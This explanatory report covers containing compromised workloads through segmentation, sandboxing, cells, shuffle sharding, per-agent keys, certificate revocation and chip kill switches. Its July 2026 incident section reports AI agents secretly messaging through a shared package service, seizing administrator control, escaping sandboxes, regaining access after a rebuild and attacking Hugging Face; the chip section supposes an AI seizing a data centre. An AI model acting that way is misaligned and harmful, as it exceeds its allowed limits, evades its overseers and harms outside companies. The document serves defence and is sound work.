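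The company can then cut its stations off from its own office without cutting them off from each other. But it still depends on the phone company, and encryption would not have kept its stations connected when Telstra's network failed in July. The Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to consider an emergency plan for such an outage. It also wants operators who can't physically isolate vital systems to strengthen the boundaries around those systems.

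Small operators may struggle to do any of this. In the week the joint advice came out, a coordinated attack disrupted operational technology (OT) at water utilities in Minnesota, as Plumb reported in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (2026). NIST had published in June three model designs for secure remote access to water systems. The designs use products already on the market and suit utilities of different sizes, so a small utility can adapt one instead of designing its own.

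### Evidence that segmentation works, and why projects fail

Most of the independent evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. In one experiment that Dube reviews, a simulated attacker moved through fewer machines once firewalls separated the zones. A study of smart-home networks also found that stronger segmentation left fewer devices compromised. Performance seems to suffer little, since another study found that microsegmentation added very little delay and lost no data.

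Recent experiments have tried finer and faster ways to cut networks. *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) describes a test network that monitored robots' behavior and automatically isolated compromised ones. *Breaking Ambient Trust* tested its program-by-program rules by releasing Infection Monkey, a self-spreading test program, on an emulated copy of Stanford University's backbone network.

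Experiments like these can show that a barrier blocks the traffic it should, but they provide less evidence about how it would perform in a company with thousands of machines, forgotten connections and a compromised administrator password. Dube cites a recent review that found a lack of studies on how segmentation performs in real organisations.

Vendors offer more impressive figures. Akamai, which sells microsegmentation, commissioned a survey of 1,200 security and technology leaders and says it shows that microsegmentation shortens the time needed to contain ransomware and improves a company's position with insurers. For healthcare, Akamai claims that microsegmentation cuts the time needed to stop ransomware by up to 31%, which is a best case. Companies that buy microsegmentation may also have larger security teams, which would contain attacks faster anyway. It is easier to believe the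 finding in Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025) that basic segmentation is common and microsegmentation still rare. Dube (2026), in *Why network segmentation projects fail*, cites another industry survey in which only a third of respondents had fully implemented both coarse and fine segmentation.

Dube, who works for the network equipment maker Cisco, surveyed 400 American practitioners in February and March 2026 about segmentation projects that had failed. They rated twelve possible causes on a scale from 1 to 5. Fear of outages and business disruption had the highest average, at 4.2. Several others averaged 4.1, including poor knowledge of what was on the network and difficulty working out which connections were legitimate. The averages are too close to single out one cause, and a survey of failed projects can't show how many succeed or whether the successful ones had the same problems.

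The answers fell into four groups, ranging from projects where everything went wrong at once to better-managed projects that failed because of specific technical problems. Projects that included campus networks, which connect the buildings of a site, were more likely to fail in one of these two ways.

Teams reasonably fear outages when nobody knows which connections a service needs. A rule that blocks the wrong connection can stop the service, just as an attack could, so cautious teams leave connections open when they are unsure about them, or enforce the rules only on less critical systems. As a result, the systems they are most afraid to disrupt may have the weakest barriers.

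## Keeping tenants and workloads apart on shared computers

A firewall can separate two computers, but not two programs on the same one. Cloud providers put many customers' workloads on each server, and most large companies do the same with their own. When one turns out to be hostile, the operator can usually stop it with a single command, but it is harder to tell whether the workload has already got into anything else on the server.

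Security engineers call it an escape when a tenant breaks out of its compartment on a shared server. The operator can then no longer trust the server and will normally wipe it, which interrupts everyone on it. Suppose one of a server's 50 tenants is hostile. If it has stayed in its compartment, the operator can stop it without interrupting the other 49. But if the operator has to wipe the server because the tenant might have escaped, all 49 lose their service, even if no escape took place. Stronger barriers reduce collateral harm partly by letting the operator leave the server running.

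### What tenants share

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and what each program may use. A container is a compartment that the kernel maintains around a program so that the program can access only its own files and processes. Containers start quickly and waste little memory, but all the containers on a server share one kernel.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. An attacker who controls the kernel in one virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach another. A full virtual machine simulates a whole computer, with disks, network cards and often a screen, and the code for any of these devices may contain a mistake. Lightweight virtual machines simulate only a few devices, so they start faster and leave less code to attack. Firecracker,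 developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one program for running them.

Virtual machines on one server still share the processor and its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. One tenant can sometimes work out another's secrets from the traces left there.

Tenants can also share a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing. If they take turns on the whole chip, a faulty job may crash the others. Some NVIDIA chips can instead be split into up to seven partitions, each with its own memory and processing units. The operator can then stop the jobs in one partition while those in the others continue. However, all the partitions rely on the same driver software, and a fault that forces a chip reset stops every job on the chip.

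Confidential computing protects a tenant from the provider and from anyone who has taken over the provider's software. The processor encrypts the memory of the tenant's virtual machine so that the hypervisor cannot read it. The provider can still switch the virtual machine off, but it can't see which program inside is misbehaving, so it has to stop every program in the machine.

On a dedicated server, a single customer has the whole machine. The provider can unplug it without touching another customer's programs.

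| Arrangement | What tenants still share on the server | What the operator can stop alone | What else may have to stop after an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Kernel, processor, memory | One container | Every container on that kernel |
| Lightweight virtual machines | Hypervisor, processor, memory | One virtual machine | Every virtual machine on the server |
| Full virtual machines | The same, with more simulated devices | One virtual machine | Every virtual machine on the server |
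| GPU partitions | Driver, the chip's reset | The jobs in one partition | Every job on the chip, and perhaps the server |
| Confidential virtual machines | Hypervisor, processor | One virtual machine, with everything in it | Every virtual machine on the server, though their data may stay secret |
| Dedicated server | Nothing | One server | The customer's other workloads on it |

In all six arrangements, tenants usually still share systems outside the server. They often keep their files in one large storage system, and one set of control software starts, stops and moves everyone's workloads. An attacker who reaches the control software can do as much damage to dedicated servers as to containers.

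### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

On 17 May 2025, at a hacking contest in Berlin, the security company Wiz reported a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. A malicious container could take full control of the server, including every other customer's data and AI models. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 15 July, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025), which presumably means those with the vulnerable software, whether or not anyone attacked them. The danger was greatest in services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs.

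Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before. Wiz concludes that containers are "not a strong security barrier" and that operators should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation.

Virtualisation also had a failure that summer. In early June, researchers at ETH Zurich developed an attack they called VMScape, according to TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data*. A malicious virtual machine could use it to read secrets such as encryption keys from the host's memory. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* lists AMD's entire Zen family and older Intel models as affected. Ubuntu's 12 September notice, *VMSCAPE* (2025), narrows this to certain processors running KVM, the virtualisation system built into Linux.

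Linux developers wrote a fix that clears some of the processor's stored state when control passes from a virtual machine to the software managing it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* warns that workloads that frequently switch between the two will slow down the most. Not all administrators heard of the problem promptly. On 14 November, two months after the flaw became public, a subscriber to a mailing list run by Openwall (2025) who had learned of it through an Ubuntu fix asked why nobody had mentioned it there.

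Confidential computing has also needed repairs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes five flaws in Intel's version. The most serious let a malicious hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine, which the technology is meant to prevent. Intel gave customers corrected software between September and December 2025, before a public disclosure planned for 10 February 2026.

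Lightweight virtual machines had a cleaner record until this year. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of products that run AI-written code, records the first published escape-type flaws in Firecracker and a similar program, Cloud Hypervisor. Both of the Firecracker flaws cross the boundary between virtual machine and host, but nobody has demonstrated a full host takeover with either. According to Cloud Hypervisor's advisory, an attacker could turn its flaw into a full escape.

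Counting published flaws is a poor way to rank these barriers, because researchers look harder at popular software and a barrier with no published flaws may not have been examined. It is safer to assume that any barrier will sometimes fail and to use two that are unlikely to fail together. If two independent barriers each fail in one year out of 20, both fail in the same year once in 400 years on average. But if both rely on the same driver or password, they may fail together nearly as often as either fails alone.

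### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, a service shared by many workloads undid much of the isolation between them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It ran each AI agent in its own compartment to isolate it from the others, but all the agents could reach an internal package service from which they installed software.

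METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the package service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR understands that the package service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart.

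Each agent ran in its own compartment, which engineers call a sandbox, but all the agents could write to one service. That service connected every agent with every other, however good the sandboxes were, just as the management server linked every segment of a network. Some of the sandboxes also failed. OpenAI reported that two agents gained control of the virtual machines that ran their sandboxes.

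Agents had been leaving each other messages in the package service since May, and in early July OpenAI discovered that some had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it, and removed a credential that many workloads had shared. While workloads shared that credential, staff could not revoke one agent's access alone. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. The rebuild had removed the intruders' accounts and fixed the flaws that staff knew about, but the agents still shared a place where they could write.

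Stopping the agents didn't remove what they had stored, either. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and its containment measures affected far more than the tests. It first cut off outbound network access for every workload in the research environment. It also blocked their access to the package service, which it later removed. Staff began rebuilding a whole cluster of servers, along with its database and storage. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all workloads using the family of models involved, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives.

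Some of this breadth was probably sensible, because staff knew little about where the agents had been. But OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task, so it evidently wanted a more selective shutdown than was possible in July. It has also required every workload in that environment to run in a lightweight virtual machine, and is adding two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk workloads.

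Two other boundaries seem to have held. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products. Agents also took over a customer's container at the cloud provider Modal, which said that its platform's isolation was not compromised "in any way". Both companies have an interest in saying so, but the Modal case illustrates the difference between losing control of one tenant's container and losing control of the server it runs on.

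### Dividing a service into cells

OpenAI's agents could find each other because they used the same package service. An operator can limit such contact by running several complete copies of a service and assigning each customer to one. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) calls these copies cells. Each has its own servers and database, ideally in a separate cloud account, and no cell depends on another. With ten equal cells, shutting one down affects a tenth of the customers.

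A router in front of the cells looks up which cell each customer belongs to and forwards the request there. AWS also recommends an override table, which can send a particular customer to a chosen cell, for example to quarantine that customer. A company that suspects a customer could move it into a cell of its own, watch it there, and later switch off that cell without affecting anyone else. But the move involves copying the customer's data, which may bring the attacker's files along. The company also can't tell from the move whether the attacker has already taken over the old cell.

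With 100 cells instead of ten, shutting one down affects 1% of customers. Smaller cells are also cheaper to test at full load. But staff must update and monitor 100 copies, and each cell has less room to balance busy customers against quiet ones. The number of servers need not rise much, because an operator can divide 30 existing servers among several cells. AWS still warns of higher infrastructure costs, greater complexity and the need for special tools.

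The cells still share a router, so AWS advises making it as simple as possible. They also share a control plane, the software that creates, moves and deletes cells. AWS designs its services so that existing workloads keep running when the control plane fails. A defender can therefore shut off a compromised control plane without interrupting customers, but any hostile workload also keeps running. Stopping it requires another method, such as closing the server's network port.

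### Shuffle sharding

AWS developed another way to divide customers when it built Route 53, its Domain Name System (DNS) service. Attackers often flood a customer's domain with traffic, which can overload the servers and take down other customers. AWS found that buying enough filtering equipment to protect every domain would cost tens of millions of dollars, so it changed how it assigned customers to servers.

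AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method with an example of eight servers, two for each customer. The simple arrangement divides the servers into four fixed pairs. If the operator has to shut down a hostile customer's pair, a quarter of the customers lose service. Shuffle sharding lets the pairs overlap, which raises the number of possible pairs to 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. One customer may have servers 1 and 4, for example, and another servers 1 and 8.

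Suppose the hostile customer is on servers 1 and 4 and the operator shuts down both. If the customers are spread evenly over the 28 pairs, only 1 in 28 loses both servers. Another 2 × 6 = 12 pairs combine server 1 or 4 with one of the other six, so 12 in 28 customers lose half their capacity. The other six servers form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and the customers on them are unaffected.

| Effect on customers | Four fixed pairs | Shuffle sharding |
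|---|---|---|
| Lose both servers | 7 in 28 | 1 in 28 |
| Lose one server | 0 in 28 | 12 in 28 |
| Lose neither | 21 in 28 | 15 in 28 |

Both arrangements lose a quarter of their total capacity. Shuffle sharding spreads the loss so that few customers lose both their servers, but it works only if customers' software tries the second server when the first doesn't respond, and that server has room for the extra work. In this example, each server normally carries half the load of seven pairs. After the shutdown, two of those pairs depend on it completely, so it carries nine half-loads instead of seven. The servers can handle this only if they normally run below 7/9, or about 78%, of their capacity. Fixed pairs don't need that reserve for this kind of shutdown, because customers on the other pairs are unaffected.

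The odds improve quickly with more servers. Route 53 gives each domain four of its 2,048 virtual name servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS can therefore ensure that no two domains share more than two name servers, and it can move a domain under attack to separate capacity. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding* describes the same technique in a monitoring system, where a single tenant that used up the memory could otherwise affect everyone.

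Shuffle sharding is less suited to containing an attacker who can escape isolation. In the example, the hostile customer shares at least one server with 46% of the other customers (13 in 28), compared with 25% under fixed pairs. An escape on those servers would therefore expose nearly twice as many customers' data. Overlapping pairs are therefore better for an operator worried about overload, while one worried about theft may prefer fixed pairs. AWS allows shuffle sharding within a cell but not across cells, which limits how many neighbours an attacker can have.

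An attacker may also have two accounts on server pairs that don't overlap, in which case the operator has to shut down four servers. That cuts off 6 in 28 customers completely and leaves another 16 in 28 with half their capacity. With fixed pairs, it would cut off half of all customers.

### When dedicated hardware is worth its cost

The usual argument for sharing is that most customers don't need a whole server most of the time. Suppose 100 customers each need one full server 10% of the time, at random and independently. With dedicated hardware, they would need 100 servers, each idle 90% of the time. If they shared, they would need ten servers on average, and 20 would be enough more than 99.9% of the time. Real customers tend to be busy at the same hours, so the actual saving in servers is less than the 80% in this example.

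Sharing servers saves little when customers are always busy. If each of 100 customers needs a server 90% of the time, sharing can save only about ten servers, even in the ideal case. A company that trains large AI models may keep its GPUs busy around the clock, in which case dedicated machines would cost it little extra. Sharing makes more sense for small AI services that receive a few requests an hour.

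Sharing can also get flaws fixed sooner. A large provider has staff to watch for security bulletins and can update thousands of servers itself. It may also receive fixes before the public learns of the flaw, as Intel's customers did in 2025. A small company with its own server has to notice the bulletin, schedule downtime and install the update. If it rents a dedicated server, the provider may do some of this work, but the company still needs a second machine to keep its service running during the update.

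A flaw that lets one tenant attack another matters much less on a server with only one tenant. Some customers will pay for this isolation, and AWS notes that "a surprising number" are willing to buy a cell of their own.

Dedicated hardware doesn't separate a customer's own workloads from each other, though. The agents in the July incident and the other research workloads that lost their network access all belonged to OpenAI, so dedicated hardware from a cloud provider would not have kept them apart.

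A company can reduce this kind of entanglement cheaply by choosing which workloads share a server. Suppose it has 20 servers and runs ten AI agents, each on a different server alongside payroll, orders and other business programs. If it suspects that all ten have escaped, it has to wipe half of its servers. If it had put the agents together on one server with no business programs, it would have to wipe only that server. But grouping the agents makes it easier for a compromised agent to reach the others, so each still needs its own virtual machine and, where possible, its own copy of any service it can write to.

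Programs that have to keep running should each have a machine to themselves. A water company's control server may use only a tenth of a machine's capacity, but giving it the whole machine means that nobody has to stop the pumps to remove a harmful program on the same machine.

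## Making accounts, keys and addresses revocable one at a time

Two programs on separate machines may still log in with the same password. When a hostile program runs somewhere the defender can't reach, such as a rented server abroad, the defender has to block it by its account, key, certificate, domain name or internet address. If n users share one of these labels, revoking it to stop one of them also cuts off the other n − 1.

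A precise name doesn't help much if the defender can act only on a coarser one, as Microsoft discovered in 2014.

### Microsoft and No-IP, 2014

No-IP lets people reach a home camera or a small server by a fixed name even when its internet address changes. Each customer picks a hostname under one of the company's domains. Some customers used their hostnames to control infected PCs. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals, Innocents Alike*, Microsoft said that criminals behind one common family of malware used No-IP rather than similar providers 93% of the time.

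On 30 June 2014, a US court order gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft was supposed to block about 18,400 listed hostnames and let all other traffic through, but No-IP said that Microsoft's systems couldn't handle the volume. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reported that the disruption affected nearly 5 million hostnames and 1.8 million customer websites and devices. Microsoft blamed a "technical error" and gave the domains back after two days. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reported that the last customers came back online after nearly a week.

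About 270 hostnames stopped working for each one on Microsoft's list. No-IP could find only a little over 2,000 of the listed hostnames still active. If only those are counted, the ratio is about 2,500 to one.

Microsoft knew which hostnames it wanted to block, but the court order gave it control of whole domains. It had to rely on a filter to separate those hostnames from the rest, and that filter carried everyone's traffic from the first hour. No-IP could have switched off the listed hostnames one by one, but Microsoft hadn't told the company about the seizure in advance. Even without No-IP's help, Microsoft could have taken over only one domain first and would probably have found the fault while cutting off far fewer people.

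### Shared addresses in Spain, 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona told Spanish internet providers to block addresses that carried pirated broadcasts of LaLiga, the country's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025. Customers of two providers, Movistar and O2, found that unrelated websites failed during matches, according to Xataka On's *Spanish Soccer League Ordered ISPs to Block Access to Cloudflare*.

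Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors to speed up and protect the sites, and it puts thousands of customers behind the same IP address. A browser specifies which site to load only after it connects to that address, so an internet provider that blocks the address blocks every site behind it.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the effect between January and June 2026. OONI is a nonprofit that tracks internet censorship with software that volunteers run. It counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of connections from a Spanish network failed while fewer than 1% failed from Frankfurt, or if one Spanish provider intercepted connections to it. OONI then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used those addresses.

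The blocks covered 7,441 addresses and affected 554,507 domains at some point, about 6% of the list. In many match hours, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses was enough to disrupt more than 400,000 domains. The harm depended heavily on how each company assigned its addresses:

| Company's network | Blocked addresses | Affected domains | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
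| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 2.7 |

Amazon mostly gives customers addresses of their own, so a block on one of them reaches few others.

Cloudflare, which has fought the blocks in court, paid for part of the study, although OONI says it worked independently. Some of the affected domains were the pirate sites themselves. Others, such as those of the Australian Senate and an English district council, probably have few visitors in Spain, so the half a million domains shouldn't be read as a count of Spanish businesses. But the blocks have also hit services that Spaniards use. Redsys, which processes online payments, had repeated trouble during matches, and some of the affected merchants didn't know why, according to Mediafax's *Mii de site-uri din Spania dispar de pe internet*.

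LaLiga says that piracy costs Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year. The European Union's intellectual property office accepts that blocking an address may be the only practical option when a hosting company won't cooperate. Its 2023 discussion paper, which OONI summarises, recommends sparing addresses known to serve many customers and limiting blocks to the live event. Spanish providers mostly limited blocks to match times but still blocked shared addresses. However, sparing those addresses would give pirates a reason to move to them.

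The hosting company can avoid this dilemma because it can tell its customers apart and remove just one. It would have to act within minutes, though, because a match lasts less than two hours.

The people who decide on the blocks also bear little of the harm. Telefónica, which owns Movistar, sells both internet access and football broadcasts, and OONI asks whether that is a conflict of interest. In March 2025 the Barcelona court rejected a challenge by Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish security association. In 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because it lacked special constitutional significance, according to a LaLiga statement in Infobae's *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026). The Constitutional Court therefore did not rule on whether the harm to other sites was proportionate. The blocks returned with the new season. Camiña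 (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, quotes a comparison of the blocks to knocking out a neighbourhood's transformer to stop one illegal connection.

An Austrian court issued a similar order without notifying Cloudflare. To stop 14 websites, it had providers block 11 shared addresses, which cut off thousands of other sites over two days, according to Cloudflare.

### Removing malware from home routers

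The FBI avoided this problem when it acted against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. The group had infected hundreds of American home and small-office routers with malware called KV Botnet and used them to hide where its attacks came from. Blocking the routers' addresses would have cut off the homes and offices behind them.

The FBI got a court's permission in December 2023 to remotely delete a China-run botnet's malware from home and office routers, and took steps against reinfection, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Officials publicly confirmed the operation on 31 January 2024, The Record's *US confirms takedown of China-run botnet targeting home and office routers* reported. The household and the intruder shared an address, but the malware was a separate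 program that the FBI could remove on its own.

The claim that the routers kept working normally comes from the government that ran the operation. The protection was also temporary. Most of the routers were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates, and the FBI asked owners to replace them, according to Candid.Technology. The US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that the method worked again on a larger scale, disrupting a botnet of more than 200,000 devices whose operators tried and failed to stop the FBI.

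An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may use only the system's ordinary functions. The defender then has no malware to delete and has to revoke the password instead.

### Giving each agent its own key

An organisation should give each of its workloads and AI agents a separate identity, with a key that nothing else uses. If an agent uses an employee's login, revoking the agent's access also locks out the employee. If an agent starts other agents, they need their own identities too.

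Standards for this are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, asked companies and officials how to identify and control agents that act with little supervision. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

The next step is to make the keys expire quickly. An issuing service checks that a request comes from a legitimate agent and gives it a key that works for, say, an hour. The agent collects a new key before the old one expires. A stolen copy stops working when the key expires, even if nobody knows about the theft. Chip licences apply the same principle to hardware.

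Staff also need an inventory that lists, for each credential, the program that uses it, the systems it opens and who can revoke it. Keys pasted into scripts are easy to miss, just as Colonial Pipeline missed its old remote-access profile.

Revocation may take longer than staff expect, because many services check only a key's signature and expiry time and so accept a revoked key until it expires. If they also download a list of revoked keys every five minutes, the delay falls to about five minutes. A program that has already logged in may stay logged in after its key is revoked, so staff have to close its open sessions as well.

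Sometimes staff don't know which keys the intruder has and need to replace them all. They have to remove the intruder from the service that issues keys first, or the intruder can steal the new ones. Then they deliver the new keys, check that each program works with its new key, and revoke the old ones. Rehearsing the replacement shows which programs can't accept a new key without an engineer's help.

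### An example with 500 agents

Suppose a company runs 500 AI agents that look up orders in one database. They all use the same key, which lasts a year. One agent copies thousands of customer records. The database log shows the same key for every request, so staff can't tell which agent was responsible. They revoke the key, and all 500 agents stop. If an engineer needs six minutes to give each of the other 499 agents a new key, restoring them all will take about 50 hours of work.

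If every agent had its own hourly key, staff could trace activity in the log to one agent. They could then revoke that agent's key and tell the issuing service not to give it another, while the other 499 agents kept working.

Now suppose the thief also copied a second agent's key, and nobody noticed. If keys expire after an hour, the copy works for at most 60 minutes, or 30 on average if the theft happened at a random moment in the key's life. If each agent has a separate key that lasts a year, the copy works for up to a year. The company needs both separate keys, to reduce the number of agents that stop when it revokes a key, and short lifetimes, to limit how long an undetected copy works.

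| | One shared key, lasting a year | 500 keys, lasting a year | 500 keys, lasting an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that stop when staff revoke one agent's key | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Longest time an unnoticed stolen copy works | 1 year | 1 year | 1 hour |
| How long agents can run if the issuing service fails | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months | 30 to 60 minutes |

The last row assumes that agents renew their keys halfway through each key's lifetime. It shows that short lifetimes make every agent depend on the issuing service. If that service is down for more than an hour, all 500 agents stop, just as they would if staff had revoked a shared key. The company therefore needs a second issuing service, or longer-lived keys for programs that must run through an outage.

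Expiry also does not shut out a thief who still controls the second agent, because the agent will keep collecting new keys until staff stop it.

Under the earlier threshold rule, separate keys make it reasonable to act on weak evidence. If stopping any agent, including the suspect, does 1 unit of harm in lost work, and a real theft would do 1,000, the threshold is 50% with the shared key and 0.1% with separate keys.

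### DigiNotar, 2011

Certificates can share another kind of label, the name of the company that signed them. A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Browsers accept certificates signed by any certificate authority on a built-in list, so an intruder who controls one authority can impersonate almost any site.

An intruder took over all the certificate servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, including one for Dutch e-government services, and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July 2011. Investigators eventually found 531 forgeries, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Attackers used a forged Google certificate to intercept the traffic of users at 298,140 internet addresses. Over 99% of the addresses that checked this certificate were in Iran, according to DShield's *DigiNotar audit*. DigiNotar revoked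 the Google certificate on 29 August, the evening the forgery became public, according to the *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that investigated. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately to its customers or the authorities.

DigiNotar could have revoked only the forged certificates if investigators had been sure they knew of them all. They couldn't be sure, because the intruder had controlled every certificate server. The Dutch government and the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which made its genuine certificates useless too. Government bodies that relied on them had to work hard to keep their services running, and DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

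A government website could prepare for browsers rejecting its certificate authority by keeping a spare certificate from a second authority. Its staff could then switch certificates in minutes. They would still have to find and change every program that accepts only the first authority's certificates.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules for public website certificates, voted in April 2025 to shorten their lifetimes. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the dates:

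| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The 200-day limit is therefore in force now. Stanford issues certificates for 199 days, according to Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*.

The ballot argues that a certificate records facts as they stood on the day of issue, and that the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed, for example because the owner let the domain lapse. It also argues that browsers enforce expiry far more reliably than revocation. A browser can check expiry using only its clock, but to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, it may have to contact another server, which can be slow, overloaded or unreachable.

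Shorter lifetimes also give staff practice at replacing certificates. Certificate authorities already have to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so website owners should be able to replace theirs in that time. The CA/Browser Forum concedes that many aren't set up to do so. A company with 1,000 certificates now has to replace at least five a day on average, and by 2029 about 21. Few companies will do that by hand, and software that can replace 21 a day can probably replace all 1,000 in an emergency, provided the authority can issue them fast enough.

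The new 47-day limit would not have helped much against the DigiNotar intruder. The Google certificate forged on 10 July 2011 would have expired by 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it, and the intruder could have issued another. Short lifetimes help much more against a thief who has copied a key than against one who controls the issuing service.

They also conflict with long isolation, as the water company's 30-day certificate did. But the Forum's limits apply only to certificates for servers on the public internet, so a plant that runs its own certificate server can set longer lifetimes.

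### Credentials that the intruder created

An inventory lists only the credentials that the organisation knows it issued. An intruder with administrator rights can create others, such as an account with an ordinary name like "backup-service-2", and could use them to log back in even after staff had revoked every key on the list.

Comparing the inventory with the issuing service's records may reveal the extra account, unless the intruder has altered those records. At DigiNotar, investigators found two certificates in the systems for government and other high-assurance certificates that they couldn't match to any valid one, according to DShield. An intruder who has copied the issuing service's signing key can make credentials on another computer, leaving no record with the service. Staff then have to replace the signing key, which invalidates everything it signed, so all 500 agents would need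 new keys at once.

The alternative is to accept only credentials on a list of genuine ones, which blocks forgeries without needing a list of them. On 1 September 2011, staff changed the DigiNotar server that browsers used to check whether a certificate was still valid, which Fox-IT says effectively revoked all the remaining forgeries. But this check protects only browsers that request a certificate's status and receive a reply, and an attacker who is intercepting a connection may be able to block the request.

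Once a company rejects unlisted credentials, a gap in its inventory no longer lets an intruder stay, but it may stop a legitimate program that somebody forgot to record. To find such programs in advance, the company can spend several weeks logging what the rule would reject before enforcing it. The log would still miss a program that runs only once a year. Staff would also have to investigate each unknown credential before adding it to the list, since it might belong to an intruder.

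## Switching off chosen AI chips

Revoking a key stops a hostile program only if another machine checks the key. Someone with physical control of a computer can run programs on it without logging in anywhere. A thief with a rack of stolen AI chips, a company that defies an order to shut down, or an AI system that has taken over a data centre's control software could keep computing after defenders had closed every account. To stop them from a distance, defenders need a switch inside the chip.

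A chip that can be switched off against its holder's wishes has to be built so that it stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. Trains have a similar device, a pedal or handle that stops the train if the driver lets go. The permission is a chip licence, a signed message that expires. To switch off one chip, the authority that issues licences withholds the next one. If the chip instead stopped only when it received a signed "off" message, the holder could block the message by unplugging the network cable or moving the chip to a shielded room. With licences, those steps don't help the holder, because they block the next licence too.

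### How a chip licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, all over an AI chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has permission. The process has five steps:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block does no work.
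2. The block generates a random number, known as a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser, for example a national regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block halts, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

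The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie makes it 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block used two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. The chance that a new number matched any of the old ones would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The authoriser signs each licence with a private key, and the block checks it with the matching public key, which the manufacturer builds permanently into the circuit. An attacker who takes the chip apart therefore won't find the private key needed to sign a licence.

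The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of the block. Engineers have built compact versions with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. Counting four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. But Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate users' chips from working.

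The chip needs so many blocks because an attacker could probably defeat one. A sudden change in voltage or a laser pulse can make a circuit skip a check, and a focused beam of ions can rewire it. With thousands of blocks, the attacker has to repeat this without damaging the working circuits beside them. If a trick worked on each block 99.9% of the time, independently, it would work on all 10,000 in only about one attempt in 22,000.

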